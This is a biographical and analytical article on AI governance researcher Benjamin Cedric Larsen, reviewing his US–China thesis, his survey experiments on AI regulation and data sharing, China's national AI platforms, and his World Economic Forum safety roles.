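# Benjamin Cedric Larsen: career and research on AI governance

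## Education and career from Copenhagen and Beijing to the World Economic Forum

Benjamin Cedric Larsen is a researcher on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which in ordinary use means the policies, laws and institutions that steer how people build and use the technology. He trained in Copenhagen and Beijing and wrote a doctoral thesis on how the United States and China govern AI. He then worked for the World Economic Forum, the organisation near Geneva that brings large companies together with governments and holds a yearly meeting in Davos. By 2025 his job there was AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through error, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Few people have moved from fieldwork on Chinese AI policy to safety work at a global business forum, which is the main reason to read his publications together. (Thomas Larsen of the AI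 Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a different person.)

### Studies and work in Denmark and China

Larsen studied public management for a dual master's degree at Copenhagen Business School and Beijing's Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Benjamin Cedric Larsen*, a Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center profile from his time as a visitor at Stanford University. Before his doctorate he worked in China, for the Danish foreign ministry and in the technology industry. The profile lists the technology work only as "NJU Electronics / JD AI", with no dates or job titles, and the slash leaves it unclear whether he had one employer or two. JD AI is the artificial-intelligence arm of the online retailer JD.com. *Benjamin Larsen*, a profile from the Washington think tank New America, gives the same account in nearly the same words. Both are probably based on text he supplied, so the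 second adds little confirmation.

He then became a doctoral fellow of the same two institutions. He studied Chinese industrial policy before AI. The course directory Coursalytics carries an undated copy of an early profile, *Benjamin Cedric Larsen*, in which he describes research on China's "strategic emerging industries", the sectors that the Chinese government picks out for support. He names new energy vehicles, next-generation information technology and the automated manufacturing known as Industry 4.0, but does not mention AI. He wanted to know whether policies and regulations could spur innovation in those industries and draw firms into clusters.

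He was a visiting student researcher at Stanford from March 2019 to March 2020, and by the time he arrived he had begun asking that question about AI. The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center lists his interests as the organisation of leading AI ecosystems and the role of the state in governing the digital platforms that shape AI innovation. Jean Oi had invited him to the centre, and he later called Stanford's research on AI governance "a transformative experience". The change is visible in his thesis. Half of it concerns the United States, and much of it deals with regulation, ethics and privacy, whereas the early profile is about industrial policy.

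### The doctoral thesis

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence: Lessons from the United States and China* (2022), Larsen asked how the two countries govern AI and what some of the broader implications are for AI governance. His main supervisor was Ari Kokko of Copenhagen Business School. His co-supervisors were Nis Høyrup Christensen, of the same school, and Yu Jiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

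Larsen signed the acknowledgements in San Francisco in June 2022 and defended his thesis in Copenhagen on 27 September. Copenhagen Business School's *PhD defence* (2022) lists the assessment committee: Nicolai Pogrebnyakov of the school as chair, Ingrid Schneider of the University of Hamburg's faculty for mathematics, informatics and natural sciences, and Hin-Yan Liu of a centre for comparative law at the University of Copenhagen. The defence came two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the thesis deals with the AI of the 2010s: facial recognition, speech recognition, self-driving cars, and algorithms that rank people and information.

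A synopsis of six chapters introduces four articles, each of which answers its own question.

| Article | Country | Question | Co-authors | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns?* | United States | How do different kinds of AI regulation, or even the prospect of it, affect firms and their response to ethical concerns? | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Michael Webb, Yong Suk Lee | Published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* |
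| *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* | United States | How do AI technologies gain legitimacy and become established? | None | Published in the proceedings of a 2021 conference on AI, ethics and society |
| *Government Mechanisms for Platform Boundary Resource Tuning* | China | How can governments influence the tools and rules of innovation platforms? | None | Submitted |
| *US–China Tech Competition and the Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* | China | How does technological competition affect preferences about data privacy? | Jingxin Wu, Yong Suk Lee | Submitted |

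The first and last articles report survey experiments, in which researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups of respondents so that they can attribute differences in the answers to that information. The second article is mainly theory, with American examples. The third is a case study of China's National Open Innovation Platforms for AI, a state initiative. An innovation platform is a technical base, such as a software framework with data and tools, on which other firms build products. Its "boundary resources" are the tools and rules the owner uses to let outsiders build on it and to limit what they do.

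Larsen reports 24 months of field research in China and the United States, 4,391 survey observations, 16 interviews and more than 2,000 archival records. The survey observations come from two experiments on different subjects, one about American regulation and one about Chinese citizens' data, so Americans and Chinese did not answer the same questions. None of the four articles covers the same topic in both countries. Larsen compares the two countries in the synopsis by setting the articles' results beside an account of each country's policies.

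He chose this design deliberately. He conceded that each of the four areas (regulation, the acceptance of AI, innovation policy and great-power competition) could have filled its own thesis, but scholars had studied them separately and had written little about how they fit together. That is a good reason for breadth in a young field, though it also makes the thesis better evidence about each country separately than about the size of any difference between them.

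Larsen acknowledged other limits. He worked mostly at the level of national policy and groups, and paid little attention to how particular firms or individuals behave. The events he covered were also recent and still unfolding, since AI regulation only began to attract serious attention in the late 2010s.

### What he means by AI governance

In his thesis, Larsen used "AI governance" to mean innovation, adoption and regulation taken together, a broader meaning than the rules and oversight many writers use it for. Under his definition, a government governs AI when it funds research, helps set up a platform for developers or passes a privacy law. Companies also take part through their internal guidelines and the terms on which they let others use their software. Larsen looked for governance mechanisms at the technical, organisational and institutional levels.

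His argument for the wide definition starts from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, which spreads into nearly every sector, as electricity did. Governments want the economic gains but also want to limit harm to third parties, such as lost jobs, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Measures taken for one aim can affect the other. For example, a rule meant to protect the public may change how readily firms adopt AI, and a subsidised platform may determine who has the data and computing power to innovate. Studying regulation alone would therefore leave out what governments do to promote AI and the effects of those measures.

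Under this definition, which covers more than regulation, the United States and China matter most. They had the world's largest AI innovation platforms, led the world in AI research, and differed sharply in their political and economic systems. Larsen expected their approaches to influence what other countries did. He acknowledged that the European Union was ahead in writing new rules for data and AI, which would have made it the obvious case to study if governance meant regulation alone. He largely left it aside because none of the largest platforms was European.

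The drawback of the wide definition is that it covers both governments that restrict AI and governments that promote it, so the amount of "AI governance" in a country doesn't show how cautious that country is. The thesis also uses "AI alignment" in an different sense from AI safety research. Larsen meant bringing countries' rules and practices closer together, while safety researchers mean making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and intentions.

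Larsen briefly discussed safety in that later sense in the introduction to his thesis. He warned that competition between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom, in which neither side puts up guardrails against harmful systems. If artificial general intelligence arrived (AI able to learn any intellectual task a human can), some countries might use the power it gave them against others, and hostility between states could encourage risk-taking and cause errors. He raised these concerns in a few paragraphs as motivation, and none of the thesis's four articles covers them. Still, they make his later move to safety work look less abrupt than it does from his job titles alone.

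### Co-authors and research contacts

The economist Yong Suk Lee was Larsen's closest academic collaborator and a co-author of both survey experiments. Larsen thanked him in the acknowledgements as "a source of inspiration" who had helped him grow as a scholar. Michael Webb, also an economist, worked with them and Cuéllar on the experiment with company managers. The National Bureau of Economic Research accepted a version of it for its 2019 conference on the economics of AI. Jingxin Wu worked with Larsen and Lee on the experiment about personal data in China. She is evidently the "Melody Wu" whom Larsen thanked along with Cuéllar and Webb.

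Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has had the most public career of the group. He earned a doctorate in political science at Stanford in 2000, taught there, and sat on the California Supreme Court from 2015 to 2021. He then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In July 2026 he became director of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, and within weeks he left for the AI company Anthropic, as Social Science Space reported in *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). On 10 August he took up the new position of chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy, international engagement and relations with governments. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January and gave that up when he joined the company. He now speaks to regulators for an AI developer, but the experiment he co-authored on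 how managers respond to AI regulation predates both Anthropic roles by years, so the appointment gives no reason to doubt its results.

Larsen thanked Heather Evans and four others at Tsinghua University in Beijing for nurturing "a budding community of AI researchers in China". Evans did not co-author any of the four articles in his thesis.

### Posts at the World Economic Forum

None of Larsen's public profiles gives the date he joined the Forum. His earliest title there appears to be AI and Machine Learning Project Lead at the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco. It is listed on *Benjamin Cedric Larsen*, an undated author page at Brookings, the Washington research institute for which he wrote in a series on the economics and regulation of AI. He was already in San Francisco when he finished his thesis in June 2022, but that alone does not show that he had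 joined the Forum by then.

The earliest dated source is a December 2024 article, *AI agents can empower human potential while navigating risks* (Larsen and Li, 2024), which lists Larsen as Lead, Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. His co-author, Cathy Li, was then head of AI, data and metaverse at the World Economic Forum. She had joined in 2018 and, according to the Forum's profile *Cathy Li*, now heads its Centre for AI Excellence and oversees the AI Global Alliance, a programme of companies, governments and researchers formerly called the AI Governance Alliance.

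By December 2025 Larsen's title had changed to include "safety". He signed *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) as Initiatives Lead, AI Systems and Safety, at Li's centre. Both articles are about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using tools. In the thesis he had used "agents" as another word for AI systems. His use of "governance" had also narrowed, and in the 2025 article it mostly means what an organisation does to oversee the agents it has deployed, such as logging their actions and monitoring them in real time. The Forum published both articles with a notice that the views were the authors' own, which separates them from the reports it issues as an institution.

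On 11 March 2026 the technology company Cognizant announced a podcast interview with him, *When AI Agents Make the Call* (2026), and introduced him as the World Economic Forum's Lead for AI Safety. The Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (2026), published in May, lists him among its contributors as "Former Initiatives Lead, AI Safety". He therefore seems to have left that spring, unless Cognizant's title for him was already out of date.

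The playbook came out of a working group on safe systems within the AI Global Alliance. In the same list, the World Economic Forum thanks employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta as well as Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which suggests that Larsen dealt with both American and Chinese companies in the job. He had probably studied most of them for his doctorate on the two countries' AI industries. It is unclear where he has worked since leaving the post, and his position in late 2026 is unknown.

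## Survey experiments with company managers and Chinese internet users

Larsen's two survey experiments tested how people react to news of AI policy. American managers read about regulation, and Chinese internet users read about their country's technology rivalry with the United States. Either reaction would have been hard to measure with an ordinary survey. For example, managers who know a lot about AI law probably work at larger firms, have lawyers to consult and already use more AI, so comparing them with less informed managers would mix the effect of the knowledge with the effects of other differences between the two groups.

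Random assignment avoids this problem. With enough respondents the groups are alike on average in education, opinions and every other trait, including traits nobody measured, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the texts they read. In its simplest form the analysis fits the equation

y = α + βT + ε

where y is a person's answer, T is 1 for someone who read the text under study and 0 for someone who read the control text, α is the control group's average and ε is individual variation. The number of interest is β, the difference between the two groups' averages. Larsen and his co-authors also add background characteristics such as age and education to the equation, which sharpens the estimate and corrects for small imbalances that chance leaves behind.

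Each estimate of β has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the survey with new respondents. An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone. β measures the effect of one text relative to another, so the wording of the control text matters as much as the wording of the other texts.

### American managers and AI regulation

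In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues surveyed managers through the online panel SurveyMonkey Audience, starting in August 2019. They collected 2,610 responses and dropped non-managers, people at firms with fewer than 50 employees, and those who answered carelessly or implausibly fast. Of the remaining 1,245 managers, 42.5% worked in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology, 38.9% in retail and wholesale, and 18.6% in cars, transport and distribution.

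All of them read that early adopters of AI had begun to benefit and that 47% of companies had built at least one AI capability into their business. The next paragraph differed between five groups of 239 to 267 people:

- **Control:** The potential of AI was "vast", most organisations had a long way to go, and managers would need to think about transparency, biased data, safety and privacy. There was no mention of law.
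- **General AI law:** The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and how those systems affected safety, bias and privacy.
- **Sector rules:** Healthcare managers read about the Food and Drug Administration's plan to examine AI software before sale, and retail managers about the Federal Trade Commission's hearings on unfair practices. Managers in transport read that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars.
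- **Existing law:** Negligence, employment and civil rights law already applied to firms that used AI.
- **Data privacy law:** The California Consumer Privacy Act would take effect in 2020.

The managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI over the following year, from 0 to "10 or more". The average was 3.4. They rated the importance of five ethical issues from 1 to 5, and divided their AI budget between six uses so that the shares added up to 100%. The full article in Larsen's thesis gives these effects relative to the control group, with standard errors in brackets:

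| Text | Processes adopting AI | Concern for safety | Concern for privacy | Concern about bias | Concern for transparency | Budget share for AI strategy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 (0.26) | 0.24 (0.09) | 0.01 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.08) | +3.0 (1.2) |
| Sector rules | −0.39 (0.25) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.22 (0.10) | +2.2 (1.2) |
| Existing law | −0.62 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.22 (0.09) | 0.01 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.09) | +2.7 (1.4) |
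| Data privacy law | −0.44 (0.20) | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.11) | 0.13 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.10) | +0.4 (1.2) |
| All four together | −0.50 (0.19) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.14 (0.08) | 0.09 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.08) | +2.1 (1.0) |

The four columns on ethical concern come from a statistical model for ranked answers, in which 0.25 means roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in the underlying attitude. Concern about the fifth issue, job losses and other labour questions, showed no clear change.

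Across the four texts, reading about regulation reduced the number of processes in which managers planned to use AI by half a process, or about 15% of the average. The 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 26%.

The text about existing law had the largest effect on adoption, although that law already applied to these firms. The experiment therefore seems to have measured the effect of drawing managers' attention to legal risk, rather than the effect of a new rule. Because new general rules deterred managers about as much as existing law did, Cuéllar and his co-authors concluded that clear rules might encourage firms that have so far held back. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it, since no group read about rules that would make the law clearer.

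Some of the gap in planned adoption may come from the control text, because managers in the control group read that AI had vast potential and the others did not. The control group had also just read about safety, privacy, bias and transparency, which would tend to narrow any gap in ethical concern. Information about regulation still raised concern for safety above the control group's level, so the safety result is more convincing than the adoption result.

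According to the article's abstract, reading about regulation raised managers' concern about safety, privacy, bias and transparency. Only the increase for safety is well supported across all four texts. The evidence on bias is weak. Concern about it hardly changed among managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, even though their text listed bias and discrimination among the things firms would have to disclose. The researchers conjecture that safety is concrete and measurable, while bias is harder for managers to define or fix. They also suggest that managers expect stricter enforcement on some issues than on others, but they did not ask managers what enforcement they expected.

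#### Spending, firm size and sector

The total AI budget showed no clear change, but managers planned to divide it differently. They planned to give AI strategy, which included assessing ethical issues, a share about 2 percentage points larger than the control group did. The average share was 14.6%. Most of the increase came out of training for current staff (down 1.9 points, standard error 1.0) and AI software from outside vendors (down 1.7 points, standard error 1.1). Managers also planned to hire more managers, which fits their view of who should handle AI ethics. When asked who was primarily responsible for it at their firm, 38.6% said managers and 16.9% said the government. In *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, a plain-language account for readers in competition policy, Larsen and Lee (2022) wrote that the prospect of regulation seems to force firms to "think", at the expense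 of building up their own staff's skills.

Planned adoption fell by about 20% at firms with less than $10 million in annual revenue and by about 7% at larger firms. Only the drop at small firms is clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers attribute the difference to small firms having less money to spend on working out how to comply. This is plausible, but the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the survey doesn't settle whether small firms react more strongly.

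By sector, the fall was largest in retail and wholesale, at roughly 22%. There was none in cars and transport, which the researchers attributed to NHTSA's friendly attitude to self-driving vehicles. However, managers in that sector who read about other laws and nothing about NHTSA also showed no fall, so the explanation works only if they already knew the regulator's attitude. The sector also had only about 230 managers across five groups, too few to rule out a moderate fall.

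#### From stated plans to what firms do

The experiment recorded what managers said they would do minutes after reading a paragraph. Cuéllar and his co-authors accepted that such changes in intent may not last. They defended the measure by citing research in which people who state an intention become more likely to act on it, and argued that managers have more experience and stronger reasons to judge well than ordinary consumers. They also noted that there was little data on actual AI adoption. These points support measuring stated intent, but they don't show that a 15% fall in planned adoption would lead to an equal fall in actual adoption.

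Managers in the general-law group read that the Algorithmic Accountability Act should take effect in 2020. The researchers gave a date so that managers would not each assume a different one. The bill stalled, and its sponsors introduced a new version in February 2022. The estimate for that group therefore measures how managers responded to an imminent federal law, which American firms have not faced in that form.

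The sample is also unusual. Two-thirds of the managers were women, and about three-quarters said their firm already used machine learning. The researchers compared their sample with a 2017 government survey of about 800,000 American firms, which found much lower use of AI. Their results may therefore apply more to firms expanding their use of AI than to firms deciding whether to start.

After presenting these results, Larsen and Lee advised managers to document the purpose, training data and behaviour of their AI products, to set up audit teams that include compliance officers as well as data scientists, and to bring in outside examiners before any law requires it. They reasoned that better information would reduce managers' uncertainty. The advice is sensible, but it rests on general argument, since the experiment did not compare firms that audit their systems with firms that don't.

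### Chinese internet users and personal data

The experiment in China used the same method to test whether rivalry with the United States makes people more willing to share personal data, which companies need to train AI. Larsen, Lee and Wu reported it in the thesis. A peer-reviewed version, *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025), followed three years later.

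The thesis version has 3,146 respondents. Of these, 789 read about AI competition between the United States and China, 683 about American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and 783 about local governments monitoring citizens and collecting their data, sometimes without their knowledge or consent. The remaining 891 formed the control group. All respondents rated how willing they were to share seven kinds of data: facial and biological data, shopping records, browsing history, location, driving records, medical records and financial information. They gave separate ratings for private companies, the central government and local government.

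Respondents trusted the state with their data far more than they trusted companies. About 38% would share an image of their face with a private company, and nearly 64% with the central government. On average, they wanted 23,025 yuan for the image from a company and 2,627 yuan from the central government.

For each recipient the researchers combined the seven answers into an index with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The effects on the three indexes, with standard errors in brackets, were:

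| Text | Private companies | Central government | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China competition | 0.108 (0.039) | 0.057 (0.041) | 0.071 (0.041) |
| US sanctions | 0.101 (0.040) | 0.089 (0.043) | 0.064 (0.042) |
| Government use of data | 0.030 (0.039) | 0.018 (0.041) | 0.028 (0.041) |

In the result for competition and private companies, people who read about the rivalry scored 0.108 standard deviations higher than the control group. This effect is small. If the index is roughly bell-shaped, it is like moving a person from the middle of the control group to a point with about 54% of the group below them. The effect is probably real, since the estimate is 2.8 times its standard error and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 95% range runs from about 0.03 to 0.18.

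The increase also appears for most kinds of data and is clearest for financial information, facial data and location. Both the competition text and the sanctions text raised support for companies using personal data to target advertisements and to charge customers different prices.

The effects for government are weaker. Only one, the effect of sanctions on willingness to share with the central government, is more than twice its standard error. The thesis tables don't fully support the closing summary of the 2025 abstract, that reminders of the rivalry increase willingness to share with private companies "and the government". The tables also don't show that companies gained more than the government, because the ranges overlap heavily.

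Reading about government data collection had almost no effect, except that people became more willing to share medical records with private companies (0.090, standard error 0.043). The researchers suggest that respondents came to see companies as safer keepers of medical data than public institutions. But the three main tables contain 108 estimates, and a few would be statistically significant by chance even if none of the texts had any effect. This result is more likely to be one of those because it is isolated and nobody predicted it.

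#### Whether nationalism explains the result

Larsen, Lee and Wu interpret the increase to mean that the texts stir up nationalism, which makes people more willing to support Chinese companies with their data. In the 2025 abstract, they call nationalism "likely the mediating factor" because men and college-educated people responded more strongly.

That evidence is indirect. Men and graduates may differ from others in their interest in technology, use of apps or knowledge of the sanctions, and any of these differences could explain their stronger response. To show that nationalism explains the effect, the researchers would need to show that the texts increased nationalism and that this increase made respondents more willing to share. The thesis includes an index of nationalism, but respondents answered its questions before reading the texts, so it cannot be used to measure whether the texts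 changed their nationalism.

Two of the outcomes measured afterwards are labelled "tech nationalistic sentiment". Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how critical personal data is to global competitiveness in AI, and how essential it is to China becoming the world leader. The "sentiment" variables are these same ratings on a standardised scale, as the matching ranges in the summary statistics show. Someone can give a high rating without any patriotic feeling, just because they believe that AI needs a lot of data.

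This points to a simpler explanation, which is that respondents may have learned, or remembered, that their data is useful and become more willing to share it with the firms that use it. Lee and colleagues report that the texts about rivalry directly increased people's belief that data is a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI. This explanation would also fit the weaker effects for government, since general patriotic feeling should raise willingness to help the state at least as much as willingness to help a company. Willingness to share with the central government had room to rise, as the average answer was only about three-fifths of the way up the scale. The two explanations can both be partly true, because people may care that data helps Chinese firms because they want China to win. Nationalism is a reasonable hypothesis on these numbers, but the effect of the texts on willingness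 to share is better established than the reason for it.

The researchers had nationalism in mind from the start, which counts in their favour. Before the survey began, Larsen (2021) entered the plan in a public registry of trials under the title *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*. The plan differed from the eventual experiment. It called for 2,400 respondents in groups of 250 to 300, who would first read about privacy violations by private companies and then about the rivalry. The final design had fewer, larger groups and replaced the text about companies with one about government. The registered outcomes were "data privacy perception" and the value people put on their data. The plan did not include a measure of nationalism or a designated main result, so registration gives less protection here than usual against picking out the most striking results afterwards.

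The groups were not perfectly balanced either. People in the sanctions group scored lower on nationalism and patriotism before reading anything, and those in the competition group were somewhat younger and less likely to have left school early. The researchers adjusted for these traits.

#### Guarded answers and actual behaviour

People in China may hesitate to criticise the state in a survey. Trust in the central government averaged about 85% of the way up the scale, against 70% for private companies, but the figures alone can't show how much of that trust is sincere. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because if everyone distorts their answers by the same amount, the distortion cancels out when the researchers compare groups.

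The bias from cautious answers does not cancel out if the text itself makes people more cautious. Someone who has just read that local officials collect data without consent has a new reason to give safe answers about the government. Some respondents may have become less willing to share data but hidden this, so the finding that this text had no effect is the least reliable in the study. The results for private companies are less vulnerable to this bias, since criticising a company carries less risk.

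The gap between answers and behaviour is also a known problem in research on privacy. In many surveys, people say they care about privacy and then share their data anyway, which economists call the data privacy paradox (Naked Capitalism, *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand*, 2021). Respondents who report being slightly more willing to share may already have been sharing as much as their apps asked for. Chen's *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* deals with this by combining a July 2020 survey of users of the Chinese payment app Alipay with the company's records of which services each person had allowed to use their data and which permissions they later cancelled. Adding such records to Larsen's experiment would show whether reading about the rivalry changes what people do.

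In a later study, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents on how people in China react to growing digital control. They treat the reaction as a weighing of risks and benefits that depends on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether people know that the state intends to control them. Larsen, Lee and Wu used a single text about government data collection, so they could not separate these two influences.

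*The Price of digital sovereignty*, a 2026 survey of 620 people in South Korea, found that those who thought their country depended heavily on foreigners for data saw more risk in sending data across borders, and that people who saw more risk were more willing to bear personal costs to protect it. The survey had no random assignment, so it shows that these attitudes are correlated, but not that one causes another. The result is compatible with the Chinese one, since in both countries people who have foreign rivalry or dependence in mind seem to favour keeping data in domestic hands.

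## Comparing how the United States and China govern AI

To compare how the United States and China govern AI, Larsen needed evidence of what the governments do, as well as the opinions of managers and citizens that his survey experiments recorded. Most of the evidence on government action that he gathered himself comes from a case study of one Chinese programme, the National Open Innovation Platforms for AI. Under this programme, the Ministry of Science and Technology names a leading company in each of several fields and expects it to share data and software with smaller firms.

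He had written about these companies before in *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (Larsen, 2019), an article for New America. He noted that members of the "national AI team" received special roles but had to serve as platforms for others. The case study in his thesis examines how a government can get private companies to serve as such platforms.

### China's national AI platforms

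The ministry chose four companies in November 2017 and had fifteen on its list by August 2019:

| Date | Companies and their fields |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Baidu (self-driving cars), Alibaba (smart cities), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (audio) |
| September 2018 | SenseTime (computer vision) |
| August 2019 | Huawei (software and hardware), JD.com (supply chains), Xiaomi (smart homes), Hikvision (video), Megvii (images), YiTu (vision computing), Ping An (finance), Qihoo 360 (cybersecurity), TAL Education (education), Mininglamp (marketing) |

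The ministry expected the companies to do research, cooperate with other firms and universities, share data and open-source software (whose code anyone may use and change), and support small businesses. They had to report their progress every year. Each company designed its own platform, and no official rule fixed how much data or software it had to release. The ministry told provincial authorities to help, which could mean public contracts, partnerships or access to government data.

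Huawei's platform is an example of what Larsen calls boundary resources. Huawei opened its cloud service ModelArts to outside developers, who can use it to prepare data and build, train and run AI models. The company also released the code of its deep learning framework, MindSpore, a set of ready-made components for building neural networks. A start-up can therefore make a product without writing those components itself.

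The theory comes from the information-systems scholars Ghazawneh and Henfridsson. They call tools of this kind "resourcing", because they bring outside developers and their ideas to the platform. They call licences and conditions of use "securing", because these let the owner control quality and exclude anyone who breaks the rules. Most earlier research explained boundary resources by the platform owner's decisions and treated laws and policies as background. Larsen asked how a government changes these resources, looking at data, software and interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange information and work together).

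Chinese public bodies hold a great deal of data but publish little of it. One interviewee contrasted this with Britain, where anyone can download large public databases. Chinese local governments instead give particular companies access to data in joint projects, which Larsen calls "hybrid platforms" because public and private partners share control. In Hangzhou, Alibaba's City Brain system analyses images from 3,000 surveillance cameras linked to 128 traffic lights. In Shenzhen, Tencent works with the city's health commission and offers residents remote screening for diabetic eye disease. Larsen says a company could later release data and tools from such projects to other developers, but doesn't document a case.

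Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime, Megvii and Huawei released their own deep learning frameworks. Chinese policymakers wanted domestic frameworks because American ones such as Google's TensorFlow dominated the field. In 2020 the industry ministry also backed Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship, cuts developers off from foreign sites. A developer at Alibaba told Larsen that a large dataset from an American or European university could take weeks to download. The developer said most large companies have a special legal connection that gets around the block. Smaller firms may not, and Larsen found that little is known about how much this holds them back. The firewall made foreign tools harder for small firms to reach while a separate policy gave them Chinese ones.

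#### What the interviews can establish

Larsen held his 16 interviews, totalling about 16 hours, in English at 14 organisations between February 2018 and early 2019. Seven were at companies that the ministry eventually chose, including two at JD.com, which joined the list only after the interviews had ended. His earlier work for JD AI may have helped him get access. He could not reach any official responsible for the programme, and suggested that industrial policy was too sensitive a subject.

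The interviews are good evidence of how managers and engineers understood the programme and the obstacles they faced. The policy documents establish what the ministry asked for. Neither source can show why officials chose these companies or whether small firms benefited. Larsen calls the amount of data that companies released "unknown".

It is also unclear how much difference the ministry made, because the companies had commercial reasons to share. The Alibaba developer said that firms release software to attract users, as any large technology company does, and share data once it benefits them. Larsen took the growth from four platforms to fifteen as a sign of success, but the ministry could have expanded the programme without knowing whether it worked. His list of the ways a government can influence a platform is useful, though he could not measure how strongly any of them worked in China.

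### How an AI technology gains or loses acceptance

In the second article of his thesis, Larsen developed a theory of why the public may reject a technology that the government promotes. He treats each use of AI as a "field" made up of the companies, customers, regulators and critics concerned with it, and classifies each field by two conditions.

One condition is how well developed the technology and its rules are. For the technology, Larsen considers its accuracy, the data it uses, and how far it acts on its own, including the harm an error would do. For the rules, he considers laws, standards, certification and audits. The other condition is whether the people involved agree on what the technology is for. Together these give four possible states:

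| | Technology and rules well developed | Technology and rules poorly developed |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | Established | Emerging or aligning |
| **People disagree** | Contested | Fragmented |

Fields can move between these states. Larsen thought self-driving cars were an emerging field that could become contested once more of them were on the road and people argued over who pays for accidents. He placed deepfakes and GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, among the fragmented fields, and warned that both could spread misinformation quickly.

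His main example is facial recognition in the United States. He distinguishes checking a phone owner's face from identifying a face in a crowd. The best algorithms for checking identity reached 99.97% accuracy in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and people accept unlocking their phones this way. Searching a crowd is less accurate because live cameras produce poorer images, and error rates also differ by sex and race. Errors are also more serious, since a police officer who trusts a wrong match may arrest an innocent person. The source of the data also caused disputes. The company Clearview had assembled about 3 billion images, many copied from social media.

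In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. During the 2020 protests against police brutality, IBM said it would not supply the technology to the police, Microsoft said it would not do so until there was a federal law, and Amazon suspended police use for a year to give lawmakers time to write rules. Larsen concluded that the technology had spread faster than the rules needed to make it acceptable, and that the companies selling it had come to want regulation. He classed the field as fragmented and thought it was becoming contested as its uses multiplied.

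The theory explains well why accuracy alone doesn't win acceptance and why companies sometimes ask for rules. It is less useful for prediction because Larsen set no threshold for "well developed" and accepted that classifying a field depends on judgement. Two analysts could therefore classify the same technology differently.

Larsen thought facial recognition was already becoming established in China, but he also wrote that Chinese civil-society groups have little ability to voice dissent. The absence of protest is therefore harder to interpret there, because it could mean that people accept the technology or that they can't object to it. Only separate evidence of what people think could settle this, such as his own survey, in which Chinese internet users were far more willing to share an image of their face with the central government than with a private company.

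### The two systems compared

Larsen compares innovation, adoption, regulation and values in the United States and China. He concludes that American AI governance is fragmented and relies too heavily on companies regulating themselves, while Chinese AI governance develops quickly under central plans.

American policymakers tried to stay ahead in AI by leaving development to the market and removing "barriers to innovation". Larsen saw the CHIPS Act as the beginning of a change in this approach. The Act was a plan to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States, and the House of Representatives approved $52 billion for it in February 2022. In 2017, China had set targets to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $158 billion). The Chinese state also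 takes small stakes in technology companies and controls seats on their boards.

However, central guidance leaves much to local officials, who adapt the national plans to local industry, so the city of Beijing concentrates on basic research and Guangdong on manufacturing and robotics. Officials' promotion usually depends on economic results, which gives them a reason to follow the centre's priorities.

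In the United States, campaigners, think tanks and some suppliers resisted the use of AI by public bodies. The Chinese government bought facial recognition on a huge scale, which also helped the industry. Larsen cites research by the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, who argue that a company with a government contract can reuse what it gains from government data in its commercial products.

**Regulation.** The United States had no national privacy law. Judges applied existing law to AI, agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration planned rules for their own sectors, and California's privacy act became the standard for much of the country. China moved faster. Its regulation of recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in apps, took effect in March 2022, and Larsen calls it the first of its kind. It gives users more control over their data and requires companies to meet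 technical standards, including audits. Companies must also promote "positive energy" and stop undesirable information from spreading. American law, by contrast, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Chinese regulation therefore protects users from companies but also extends the state's control over what users read, so it is misleading to rank the two countries simply by how strictly they regulate. Larsen also expected the regulation to be hard to follow and enforce, because officials could interpret it arbitrarily.

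**Values.** American officials presented their approach as a defence of freedom and human rights, and in 2021 a national commission on AI and security recommended "choke points" to hold back China's progress. China's 2017 plan linked AI to social stability and control. In September 2021 the United States and the European Union jointly condemned the scoring of citizens by authoritarian governments. Larsen interpreted the condemnation as aimed at China's social credit system and concluded that the two sides were becoming incompatible.

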